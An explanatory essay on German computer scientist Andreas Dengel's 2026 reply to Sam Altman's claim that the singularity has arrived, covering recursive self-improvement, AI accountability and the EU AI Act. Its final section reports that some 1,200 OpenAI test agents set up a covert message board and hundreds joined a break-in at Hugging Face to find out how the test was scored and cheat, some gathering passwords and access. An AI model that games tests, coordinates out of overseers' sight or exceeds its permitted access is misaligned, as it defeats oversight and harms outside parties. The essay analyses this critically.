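# Andreas Dengel on fears of AI, superintelligence and loss of control

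## Who Andreas Dengel is and what he was answering

Andreas Dengel is a German computer scientist who directs the Kaiserslautern site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In the summer of 2026 he published an opinion piece, *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, in reply to Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman had just announced that the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, was here. Dengel considers the singularity a long-term possibility. He grants that AI already exceeds people in many respects or soon will, but he thinks the real problem is who sets AI's goals and who is accountable for the results.

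### Posts and research

Dengel has worked for four decades on getting computers to read documents. According to Table.Media's portrait *Andreas Dengel* (2021), he began a dissertation for Siemens in 1985 on how a computer could analyse scanned pages and pick out the relevant content. He received his doctorate from Stuttgart in 1989 and spent part of 1991 at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. In 1993 he became professor of artificial intelligence at what is now RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, and scientific director at DFKI. According to his profile on DFKI's website, *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, he has headed the Kaiserslautern site since 2008 and has held the title of executive director since 2020.

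According to the profile, he has more than 600 peer-reviewed publications. His fields include machine learning, pattern recognition, document analysis and semantic technologies, which explicitly record the meaning of data so that software can process it. In 2019 a jury working for the federal research ministry named him one of the most influential scientists in 50 years of German AI, for his work on document analysis.

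His department at DFKI builds software to help office workers. DFKI's *Topic field: Knowledge Work* describes the goal as an "information butler" that follows what a person is working on, identifies the information the task requires, and fetches it without being asked from the company's scattered files and older systems. For a new support ticket, it would bring up solutions to similar tickets. Dengel co-wrote *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (Jilek, Schröder and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on ten years of this work. He also co-wrote a further review in 2026.

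None of this is research on whether AI might escape human control. The closest project in his profile is on robust and secure machine learning for security and defence systems. People probably ask him about these fears because of his position at DFKI. Founded in 1988, DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership funded by public money and by development contracts from industry. The federal research ministry, five German states and a number of technology companies have seats on its board. German journalists often ask the head of DFKI whether to be afraid of AI. Wolfgang Wahlster, then its head, addressed the fears in the German computing weekly Computerwoche (2015). Ten years later the broadcaster BR24 asked Antonio Krüger, by then the head, whether AI would kill our future, and he said no, as Saarland University (2025) reported. Dengel also has a public role of his own as AI ambassador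 for Rhineland-Palatinate, whose state government appointed him in September 2020. His subject is office work, which AI is now visibly changing.

### What the words mean

People who argue about runaway AI use half a dozen overlapping terms, and much of the disagreement over Altman's remark comes from switching between them.

*Singularity* is the oldest of the contested terms. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), cite the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Dengel similarly defines it as the point at which AI reaches or surpasses human intelligence and then extends its abilities so fast that it "essentially starts programming itself", while people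 lose track and can no longer manage its progress. By his definition, a singularity requires high ability, self-improvement and people being unable to keep up.

This is supposed to happen through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, with little or no human involvement. But AI could build its own successors without causing an explosion, depending on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first new generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. Nobody expects this pattern to continue forever, since chips and electricity run out. If each generation instead takes 50% longer than the last, because the easy gains come first, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

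*Superintelligence* refers to a system's level of ability, regardless of how the system reached it. Axel Fersen, writing for a German political discussion group in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (2026), uses the common definition, a hypothetical system that clearly outperforms people in almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though not necessarily better. Companies have used the term freely. At a press briefing in August 2025, recorded in the Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the moderator recalled that Altman had linked OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 the week before to progress towards AGI. Less than a year later, Altman declared that the singularity had arrived.

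AI can exceed people at a task without improving itself. Wahlster's example in Computerwoche was backgammon, where world champions already conceded that the best programs were stronger than the best human players. A program that wins at backgammon does not then design a better program. Present-day language models are far broader and write software, so the step from doing a task well to building a successor is smaller for them, but someone still has to show that they have taken it. Conversely, a system that was very good at AI research and mediocre at everything else could conceivably speed up its own development without being a superintelligence.

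*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or reverse what AI systems do. It can come suddenly or gradually, and it does not require superintelligence. For example, a program that copies itself onto thousands of machines may be impossible to recall, even if it is no more intelligent than the person who wrote it. Similarly, if a public authority has let software decide benefit claims for so long that nobody on the staff can do it by hand, officials cannot in practice switch the software off, even though they formally have the power to. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as cited by Fersen, today's systems do not yet have the abilities for a comprehensive loss of control, but the relevant abilities are advancing.

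Finally, *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to either, but so could deliberate misuse, for instance if someone makes a weapon with the help of an AI that does exactly as it is told. Many losses of control, like the one at the benefits office, would be bad but fall well short of catastrophe.

Dengel uses only one of these terms, "singularity". He describes recursive self-improvement without naming it, and he mentions human control as something that regulation should secure. He does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. His "long-term possibility" is a judgement about everything in his own definition taken together, not an estimate of how likely AI is to escape control in a more ordinary way or to kill people.

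### Altman's claim and how people took it

Altman made the remark on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026. He said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the interview for the business magazine *Fortune* in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Altman recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to live to see it. He now expects the result to be "hugely positive" and has begun to think about what comes afterwards.

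The words carried more weight than a podcast remark usually does because of their timing. Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which Dengel mentions when he says that Altman speaks as a businessman as well as a researcher.

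Altman meant something more gradual by "singularity" than Vinge did. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a transformation in which each new ability of AI soon becomes routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, this version begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so any new thing AI learns to do can count as a further sign of it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term in a 2005 book, had in mind an unmistakable break, with AI reaching human level around 2029 and people merging with computers around 2045. The claim that the singularity has arrived is modest and fairly easy to defend in Altman's sense, but strong in Vinge's or Dengel's. The third condition, that people can no longer keep up, is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's account. Dengel could therefore deny that the singularity has arrived and still agree with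 Altman about most of what is happening. He comes close to doing so when he calls the present change an economic upheaval and says that AI is radically changing knowledge work.

Other technology executives had been using similar language. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, a survey of the reactions, quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk had also declared the singularity. The Week dates his post to a few weeks before Altman's interview, while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a post responding to news that included the Hugging Face break-in, which would make it only days old. Musk may have said it more than once. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". Much of the industry runs on Nvidia's chips, so a commercial interest in AI does not by itself determine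 what an executive says about the singularity.

The scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. That is a little unfair to Altman, given his blog post, but fair about the podcast. Marcus also argued that people can still shut these systems off, and that it is "mainly because of greed" that they don't. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI had been able to shut its models down after the break-in, and that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them. Jackson thinks a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Neither Vinge's definition nor Dengel's includes that condition, and a system could in principle improve itself very fast in pursuit of a goal an engineer gave it. The argument that people can shut the systems off is stronger, because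 the definitions do include control and because people can check whether it is true.

Riemer and Peter, at the University of Sydney, argued that neither half of Vinge's definition applies to today's systems, because the models cannot change themselves while running and because human and machine intelligence are too different for one to "surpass" the other. Dengel differs from them on the second point. He says AI is already more intelligent than people in many respects.

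The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a middle position. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current AI still cannot keep learning from experience, and compared it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Dengel, too, lists continuous learning among the missing abilities. Bostrom also compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return without noticing. If the comparison holds, the fact that daily life seems normal is poor evidence that the singularity has not begun, but it would also be hard for Altman to know that it has.

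Several German publications also covered the subject. On 30 July, five days after the podcast, *Der Spiegel* ran a long article on self-improving software, Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, which reported that companies were raising hundreds of millions to try to develop it. In the autumn, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kontrollverlust durch KI?* discussed loss of control, and the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* recommended a documentary on the public broadcaster ARD in which leading computer scientists discussed the same question, including the possible extinction of civilisation.

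### The opinion piece as a source

Dengel's text is undated, but it answers the podcast of 25 July and was on DFKI's website by 12 August 2026. Dengel writes that the EU AI Act has been creating clear rules "since August 2026", so he or an editor probably finished the text in the first days of that month.

Dengel's piece seems to have appeared first, and perhaps only, on that website. No German newspaper or broadcaster is known to have carried it. DFKI credits the source when it reposts an article from the press. Above Karger (2026), *The Brain is not the Benchmark*, a guest article by its spokesman Reinhard Karger, it names the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the date and the page. Dengel's piece has no such credit, only a press officer's contact details at the foot. A newspaper could still have printed a version under another headline.

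The piece is a signed opinion on the website of Dengel's own employer, so it is good evidence of what he thinks but weak evidence for its factual claims, for which he cites no studies. He wrote fewer than a thousand words for a general audience, and the English version is a translation from German with some slips ("controle" for "control"), so small differences in wording should not be given much weight. Dengel remarks on Altman's business interests, but he has a milder interest of his own. DFKI earns part of its money from industry, and the remedies he recommends include knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links that people can read and check. These belong to the semantic technologies he has worked on for much of his career, though that is no reason to think he is wrong about them.

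This short text is the only available source for Dengel's views on the singularity, and there is little else by him on the question to compare it with. The Table.Media portrait of October 2021 has a headline against overestimating artificial intelligence, which fits the tone of the 2026 text, but it came out a year before ChatGPT and so is about a different technology. An interview with him that DFKI announced in its German-language magazine is about how companies can work with the centre. His recent papers on knowledge assistants are about delivering information to office workers.

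## Whether AI will surpass people and improve itself

Dengel's reply to Altman contains several claims that do not stand or fall together. Dengel holds that:

- AI is already more intelligent than people in many respects, "depending on the perspective", or soon will be;
- the singularity is a long-term possibility and is not imminent;
- people remain the "innovation engine", because they build each generation of AI with the help of the last;
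- AI still lacks continuous learning, robust world understanding, causal thinking and the lasting integration of experiences;
- Altman speaks as a businessman as well as a researcher, ahead of a planned stock market listing;
- what is happening now is closer to an economic upheaval, in which AI radically changes knowledge work.

Dengel's claim that AI exceeds people in many respects was already fairly well supported when he made it, and the evidence is stronger now. About a month later, in early September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98%, as high as the test can measure, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

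Dengel's claim about timing is harder to test because he gives no date or probability for his "long-term possibility". But there is evidence on both of his reasons for it, which are that people still drive AI development and that AI lacks important abilities.

### Who builds the next generation

Dengel says that people develop better AI systems, which then help people create the next ones, and that this pattern "stays unchanged". He adds that we are "still far from an AI that independently builds increasingly powerful AI".

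Dengel's own research centre, DFKI, has a small example of AI taking over part of the designer's job. *KI als Transformator*, the November 2025 issue of its magazine, describes ESCADE, a project that makes AI models cheaper to run. Experts normally design a neural network's structure by hand, but the ESCADE researchers had AI search for the best structure for a given use, which shrank some models by up to 90%. People still picked the use and decided that smaller was better, so Dengel's pattern holds here.

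The leading labs have gone much further. AI now writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. If writing code takes up half of a research team's time and AI does nine tenths of it instantly, the team's work takes 55% as long as before, so the team moves about 1.8 times as fast. If AI instantly did nine tenths of everything, including designing and interpreting experiments, the team would move ten times as fast, with people still doing the last tenth.

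Dengel's pattern would hold in both cases, but the faster team might well produce new systems more quickly than anyone outside the lab could understand them. His definition of the singularity includes people losing track, and people in general may be unable to keep up with AI even if some people are involved in building it.

Two mathematical results bear on whether the ideas still come from people. Anthropic published the first in August 2026, the month Dengel's piece went online. An unreleased version of its model Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it matters because that function is closely tied to the prime numbers. Scientific American wrote at the time that the problem had been open for nearly 170 years and that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress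 on it.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going". Claude did not settle the hypothesis in that attempt, but a proof followed in November, also produced with AI.

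The second result came in October, more than two months after Dengel wrote. It concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each condition involving three of them, can all be satisfied at once. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time. According to the exponential time hypothesis, this was unavoidable, and any method would need at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

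Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). In the new algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If the exponent were, for example, the square root of *n*, a problem with 2,500 variables would take 2^50 steps, which a large computer can manage, instead of 2^2,500, which no computer ever could. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis that month, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

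Neither result shows AI improving AI, since a better 3-SAT algorithm does not make Claude more capable. But if "innovation engine" means that the new ideas come from people, the 3-SAT result is a clear counterexample.

Other evidence from the autumn favours Dengel. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. As it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

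I think the gap most likely exists because mathematics is easy to check. When an idea for a proof fails, a calculation or a flaw in the argument usually reveals it, and the model can try another. Much of Epoch's work instead depends on judging what is worth finding out and whether the answer is good.

AI research contains both kinds of work. A lab can measure within hours whether a new training method reduces a small model's errors, but it has no such measurement for deciding which of many questions deserves a month of a data centre's time.

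Of Epoch's findings, the models' preference for their own output is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that AI will soon improve itself, because a system doing so without people has to recognise which of its attempted successors is actually better. The models' tendency to settle for first attempts is probably easier to fix. Claude's 650 failed ideas led to a result only after Sumner asked again, but a very simple program could also send "keep going" every few hours.

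According to Latent Space, a newsletter for software engineers who work with AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called Astra the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. An intern does real research, but someone else chooses the project and judges the result. So people were still running the process in late 2026, as Dengel said. His word "far" is harder to defend than it was in August, at least for the parts of AI research where a machine can check the answer.

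### The four missing abilities

Dengel thinks the real challenges are the abilities AI lacks, not computing power or larger models. He lists four of these abilities but doesn't explain them or say how the lack of each would hold back self-improvement. The effect would differ a good deal from one ability to another.

*Continuous learning* means learning from new experience while in use. Suppose an office assistant files an invoice under the wrong department on Monday and an employee corrects it. A human assistant would remember the correction on Tuesday, but a language model typically starts each session with the same internal settings, so it will repeat the mistake unless the software stores a note and shows it to the model. This is a serious nuisance in an office, but it would not prevent AI from improving itself from one model to the next, because a model that never changes could still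 write the training program for a successor that knows more.

Astra's results also narrow the gap. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He saw a large improvement in how efficiently the model learns to handle a new environment. Dengel could fairly reply that this is learning within a task and that he meant learning that lasts.

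*Robust world understanding* is a grasp of how things behave that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. A warehouse robot without it might learn that cardboard boxes can be stacked five high, and keep stacking them that way after a roof leak has soaked and weakened them. This understanding matters less for self-improvement at first, because most AI research takes place inside computers, and a system can write better training code without knowing how physical objects behave. It would matter more later, because a long run of improvement needs more chips and electricity, and people or machines have to build the factories and power stations.

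*Causal thinking* is the ability to work out what would change if someone intervened, as opposed to noticing which things occur together. One of Dengel's own projects, the Yield Consortium at DFKI, helps illustrate the difference. It predicts harvests months ahead from satellite images, weather, soil and past yields, and its forecasts were more than 90% accurate in tests on wheat in the United States. But a farmer might also ask whether more fertiliser would help. If farmers mostly fertilise their poorest fields, heavy fertiliser use will go together with low yields in the data. A system that only recognised patterns could then forecast the harvest accurately and still advise the farmer to use less.

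Of the four, this ability has the most obvious connection to self-improvement, because a researcher constantly has to work out which change made a model better. But a system with a weak grasp of causes can run experiments instead, training two small models that differ in a single respect and comparing them. This becomes expensive for the largest models, since a lab can't train dozens of them for comparison, so good causal judgement would save a lot of time there.

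*Lasting integration of experiences* overlaps with continuous learning, and Dengel does not say how the two differ. One reasonable reading is that continuous learning means taking in something new, while integration means connecting it with what is already known so that it improves judgement in other situations. An engineer who has worked on three failed software projects may recognise early that a fourth is failing, even if the reason is new. An AI system can search the records of all three projects and still miss the resemblance. Labs can partly compensate by training the next model on records of what the last one did. Poor integration might also help explain why the models in Epoch's test reused existing ideas, although the test does not establish the cause.

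These gaps would slow self-improvement but not rule it out, and people would still have work to do choosing research questions and running the largest experiments. How much the gaps slow it depends on how fast labs find ways around them, so they support a weaker conclusion than Dengel's "far away".

It is also unclear whether Dengel is right to play down computing power. Latent Space described Astra as OpenAI's first model from Stargate, the company's huge data-centre programme, and as "lightly looped", which refers to a change in the model's design. Because Astra had both more computing power and a new design, its gains don't show which mattered more.

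### Altman's motive, and everyone else's

Dengel writes that Altman's statements "do not merely describe a technological vision" but also attract investment. He is careful not to conclude that they are false because Altman profits from them, and he gives separate reasons for thinking the singularity is far off. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but the check has to rely on something else, such as the 3-SAT proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who gains from it.

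The blogger Pfeiffer (2026), in *Superintelligenz vs. KI-Apokalypse*, applies the same suspicion to AI companies that warn of their own product. He illustrates this with a deliberately exaggerated cartoon in which a figure in a suit shines a torch at a small, harmless AI cube and casts the shadow of an enormous robot on the wall. The figure with the torch earns money from the fear.

This argument has some merit. Warning that a product could overwhelm humanity also advertises its power, and a large company may be able to comply with strict rules more easily than a small rival. But warnings can also frighten customers and investors and lead to rules the company would rather avoid. If a commercial motive can explain both "this will be wonderful" and "this could kill us", it doesn't help much in deciding which to believe.

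A warning is more likely to be sincere if the person who gives it loses something by doing so. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Forscher* (2026) reported on 9 September that an expert at Anthropic had resigned because the technology was too dangerous, and that OpenAI's head of research was also worried. Someone who gives up a job at a leading AI company probably isn't trying to raise its share price. The resignation is good evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger. It is less clear whether a worried executive who stays in the job is sincere. Five days later, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) described a growing number of AI developers who warn of human extinction and other experts who find this exaggerated. Both groups include people with something to gain, so readers cannot tell who is right by comparing motives.

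DFKI benefits if its industrial clients believe, as Dengel does, that AI is transforming the economy and that people can manage it. He may well have good reasons for believing both, but his claims deserve the same scrutiny as Altman's.

### The economic upheaval

Dengel's examples of the upheaval include writing software, supporting research, analysing data and developing drugs. He had explained drug development in a joint interview with Antonio Krüger in DFKI's November 2025 magazine, calling the search for new uses for approved medicines an impressive example. Language software extracts information from clinical texts, machine learning looks for hidden patterns in it, and simulations test how a drug interacts with a protein. AI speeds up each step, and people still decide which disease to work on.

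AI has improved quickly at office work since Dengel wrote. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer as an office worker would, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the company's previous generation, completed 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task. Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and an employer who cannot tell in advance which ones it will fail has to pay someone to check them all. Epoch's results also show shortcomings, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at one of its tasks, analysing a data centre.

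Dengel presents the economic upheaval as an alternative to the singularity, but the two are connected. Building AI is knowledge work that consists largely of writing software, analysing data and doing research, which are among the activities he says AI is changing radically. If he is right about office work, he should expect the same change at OpenAI and Anthropic, where it would speed up the development of the next generation of AI. He could still hold that people will remain in charge there, but he would then need to explain why AI research will take longer to automate than other research. His list of abilities that AI lacks is the closest he comes to an explanation.

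### What he has kept and changed since 2021

The headline of the 2021 Table.Media portrait warns against overestimating AI. That may be an editor's wording, but Dengel was still warning against hype in 2026. The portrait credits his early software with what "we would call 'reading' in humans", putting "reading" in quotation marks. The 2026 piece contains a similar reservation, that AI can talk about ethics without experiencing the consequences of what it does.

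His emphasis on people has also lasted. In the 2025 interview he said that real innovation arises only when one knows the real problems, so researchers need close contact with the people who will use their work. He was explaining how DFKI chooses its projects and did not discuss whether AI would surpass people, but his point is close to the "innovation engine" of the following summer and is a better defence of that phrase than anything in the opinion piece. Claude could work on the Riemann hypothesis almost alone because mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly. Problems in a hospital or a tax office are rarely stated that way, so someone has to find out what is going wrong there before any system can solve it.

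The clearest new element in Dengel's 2026 position is his concession that AI is already more intelligent than people in many respects, or soon will be. This is compatible with his older warning that people expect too much of AI, since expectations can exceed even impressive abilities. It is unclear when he came to this view. Many researchers raised their estimates of AI in the years after ChatGPT appeared, but Dengel has not described a change of mind.

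## Who sets the goals and who is responsible

Dengel thinks the singularity is far off, but he sees a danger in companies and public authorities leaving decisions to existing AI, which cannot be held responsible for the results. Most of his opinion piece is about this danger and what to do about it.

### What worries Dengel

Dengel writes that AI systems can talk about ethics, name risks and summarise moral arguments, but do not experience the consequences of their actions. They "bear no responsibility, feel no empathy" and do not themselves understand how a decision affects people. Their assessments rest on statistical patterns and on goals that someone else set.

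These are separate claims, and his argument does not need all of them. Whether an AI system feels anything is very hard to test. Whether it understands what it does depends partly on whether it understands the world, which he counts among the abilities AI lacks. Responsibility is easier to judge. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant can sue the bank, the bank can lose money and a manager can lose a job, but the software has nothing to lose.

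It is less clear that experiencing the consequences matters so much, because people often make decisions that affect only others. An official who wrongly rejects a benefit claim does not suffer the hardship this causes, but the claimant can appeal, and a superior can ask the official for an explanation. Dengel's case for keeping people in charge is strongest when it relies on this kind of accountability.

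He also worries about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent built for efficiency can make excellent decisions locally and still harm society, because efficiency, legality, fairness and sustainability are different goals that inevitably conflict. He gives no example, but suppose a delivery company's agent sends its vans down a quiet residential street because this saves four minutes per trip. Each decision is right for the company, but if every delivery company does the same, the street becomes dangerous for children without anyone having decided that it should.

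### Why people should choose the goals

Dengel considers choosing goals a social and political decision, not a technical one. Traffic data can show how many minutes a shortcut saves and how many accidents it causes, but people have to decide whether the time saved justifies the accidents.

He also thinks disagreement makes societies safer. Companies see opportunities, researchers see uncertainties and lawyers see risks. The resulting conflicts slow decisions but protect against what he calls "collective maldevelopments".

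This protection depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a serious flaw in a plan one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in 125 times. Now suppose all three rely on the same AI system, which misses the flaw one time in fifty, a tenth as often as any one of them. More flaws get through than before, even though the advice is better. Real reviewers also copy each other, so the protection is smaller in practice, but a society could still become more fragile by using very good AI everywhere.

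Dengel defends emotions for a similar reason. He calls them "condensed experiences" that expand judgement. He says fear draws attention to risks, empathy protects the vulnerable, trust makes cooperation possible and curiosity drives innovation. He cites no research, but the idea is plausible where someone has a lot of experience. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient before the readings change may be drawing on hundreds of earlier patients. Fear is a less reliable guide to something new, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. Still, if Dengel is right about fear, people's fear of AI is a reason to examine the risk, though he does not draw this conclusion.

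Dengel ends by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to find the best solution for a given goal, from wisdom, which involves first asking whether the goal is the right one, what unintended consequences it could have and how to balance different interests. This distinction does not neatly separate machines from people, since a language model can list the side effects of a goal and plenty of people pursue bad goals efficiently. Dengel wants to reserve the final weighing of interests for people.

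### The remedy, with a hospital as an illustration

Dengel's remedy has a technical part, a rule about who decides, and a legal part. He does not work through a case, so a hospital that uses AI to plan its nurses' shifts serves as an illustration here.

Dengel's technical proposal is to combine several kinds of knowledge. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, could estimate how many nurses will call in sick in January. A knowledge graph could record who is qualified for intensive care. Physical knowledge would include how long it takes to get from one ward to another. Explicit norms would cover the legal rest period between shifts and perhaps an agreement to share night shifts fairly.

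The AI should then perhaps not try to give a single optimal answer. Dengel would prefer it to show different perspectives and conflicts between goals, quantify uncertainties and simulate consequences. People or "democratically legitimised institutions" would make the decision.

Suppose the AI proposes three rosters. To compare them, the hospital has to decide how much it would pay per month to lower the risk of an understaffed night by one percentage point. The last three columns show the cost of each roster plus the cost of its risk, for three possible amounts.

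| Roster | Monthly cost | Risk of an understaffed night | Total at €500 per point | Total at €2,000 per point | Total at €3,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90,000 | 8% | **€94,000** | €106,000 | €114,000 |
| B | €95,000 | 3% | €96,500 | **€101,000** | €104,000 |
| C | €100,000 | 1% | €100,500 | €102,000 | **€103,000** |

Moving from A to B costs €5,000 and lowers the risk of an understaffed night by five percentage points, so B is better than A if avoiding such a night is worth more than €100,000. Moving from B to C costs another €5,000 but lowers the risk by only two points, so C is better than B if avoiding such a night is worth more than €250,000. The data don't include that value. Nurses, patients and the finance department will probably disagree about it, and a system that recommended B without comment would be deciding the question for them.

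The example also shows why Dengel wants AI to quantify uncertainty. If the risk with roster B were 5% instead of the estimated 3%, B would not be the best choice at any value. But a manager who saw only the 3% estimate might well choose B as a sensible compromise.

Some evidence suggests that a similar approach works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has more than one answer, a person picks from it. On some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions. But those tasks had correct answers, unlike the choice between rosters. The AI also determines which rosters the manager sees. If none of them includes hiring two more nurses, the manager may not think of it.

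### What the EU AI Act secures so far

Dengel says technical solutions are not enough without rules that reliably ensure transparency, responsibility and human control. He says the EU AI Act has provided clear rules since August 2026. This is roughly right for transparency and the responsibilities of AI companies, but much less so for human control.

The AI Act's transparency rules started on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry labels.

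Since August 2025, companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. Its AI Office has a modest staff for this, which Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put at 145 people, 38 of them in the AI safety team.

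Human control is the weak point. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. When Dengel's piece went online, the Act's main provision on human oversight was therefore still more than 15 months from taking effect.

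### The Hugging Face break-in

Dengel's remedy is mostly about who should decide. Loss of control also raises the question of what keeps an agent within the role people have given it. The break-in at Hugging Face, which Dengel does not discuss, is a striking case.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in closed environments with reduced safeguards and intended them to work separately. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main purpose, judging by their written reasoning, was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.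 The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the enormous logs, so the figures are approximate.

The case supports Dengel's remark that AI can talk about ethics without acting responsibly. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. But this also counts against explicit norms, which are part of his remedy. Such norms help a system that does not know the rules, and these agents had stated the rule themselves. A norm would have stopped them only if something outside the agents had checked their actions against it and blocked the forbidden ones. Dengel does not say whether he has such a safeguard in mind.

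His point about diversity is better supported. METR found that of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Nearly all the activity came from a single internal model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hundreds of agents running on the same model evidently showed little of the disagreement that Dengel values in human societies.

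Dengel's best reply is that the break-in shows the harm a narrowly set goal can do, which is exactly what he warns about. In his terms, the agents had intelligence without wisdom. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives this reply a good deal of support. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

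This reply explains a lot, but it does not show that Dengel's remedy would work. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure an ability, not to have the agents pass the test by any means, and they had set limits, including no internet access and no contact between agents. The tendency to cheat seems to have come at least partly from training, where OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common and earned rewards. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Even if a parliament chose the right goal for an AI system, its developers would still have to make the system pursue that goal and respect its limits. Dengel's remedy assumes that this problem, known as alignment, has been solved.

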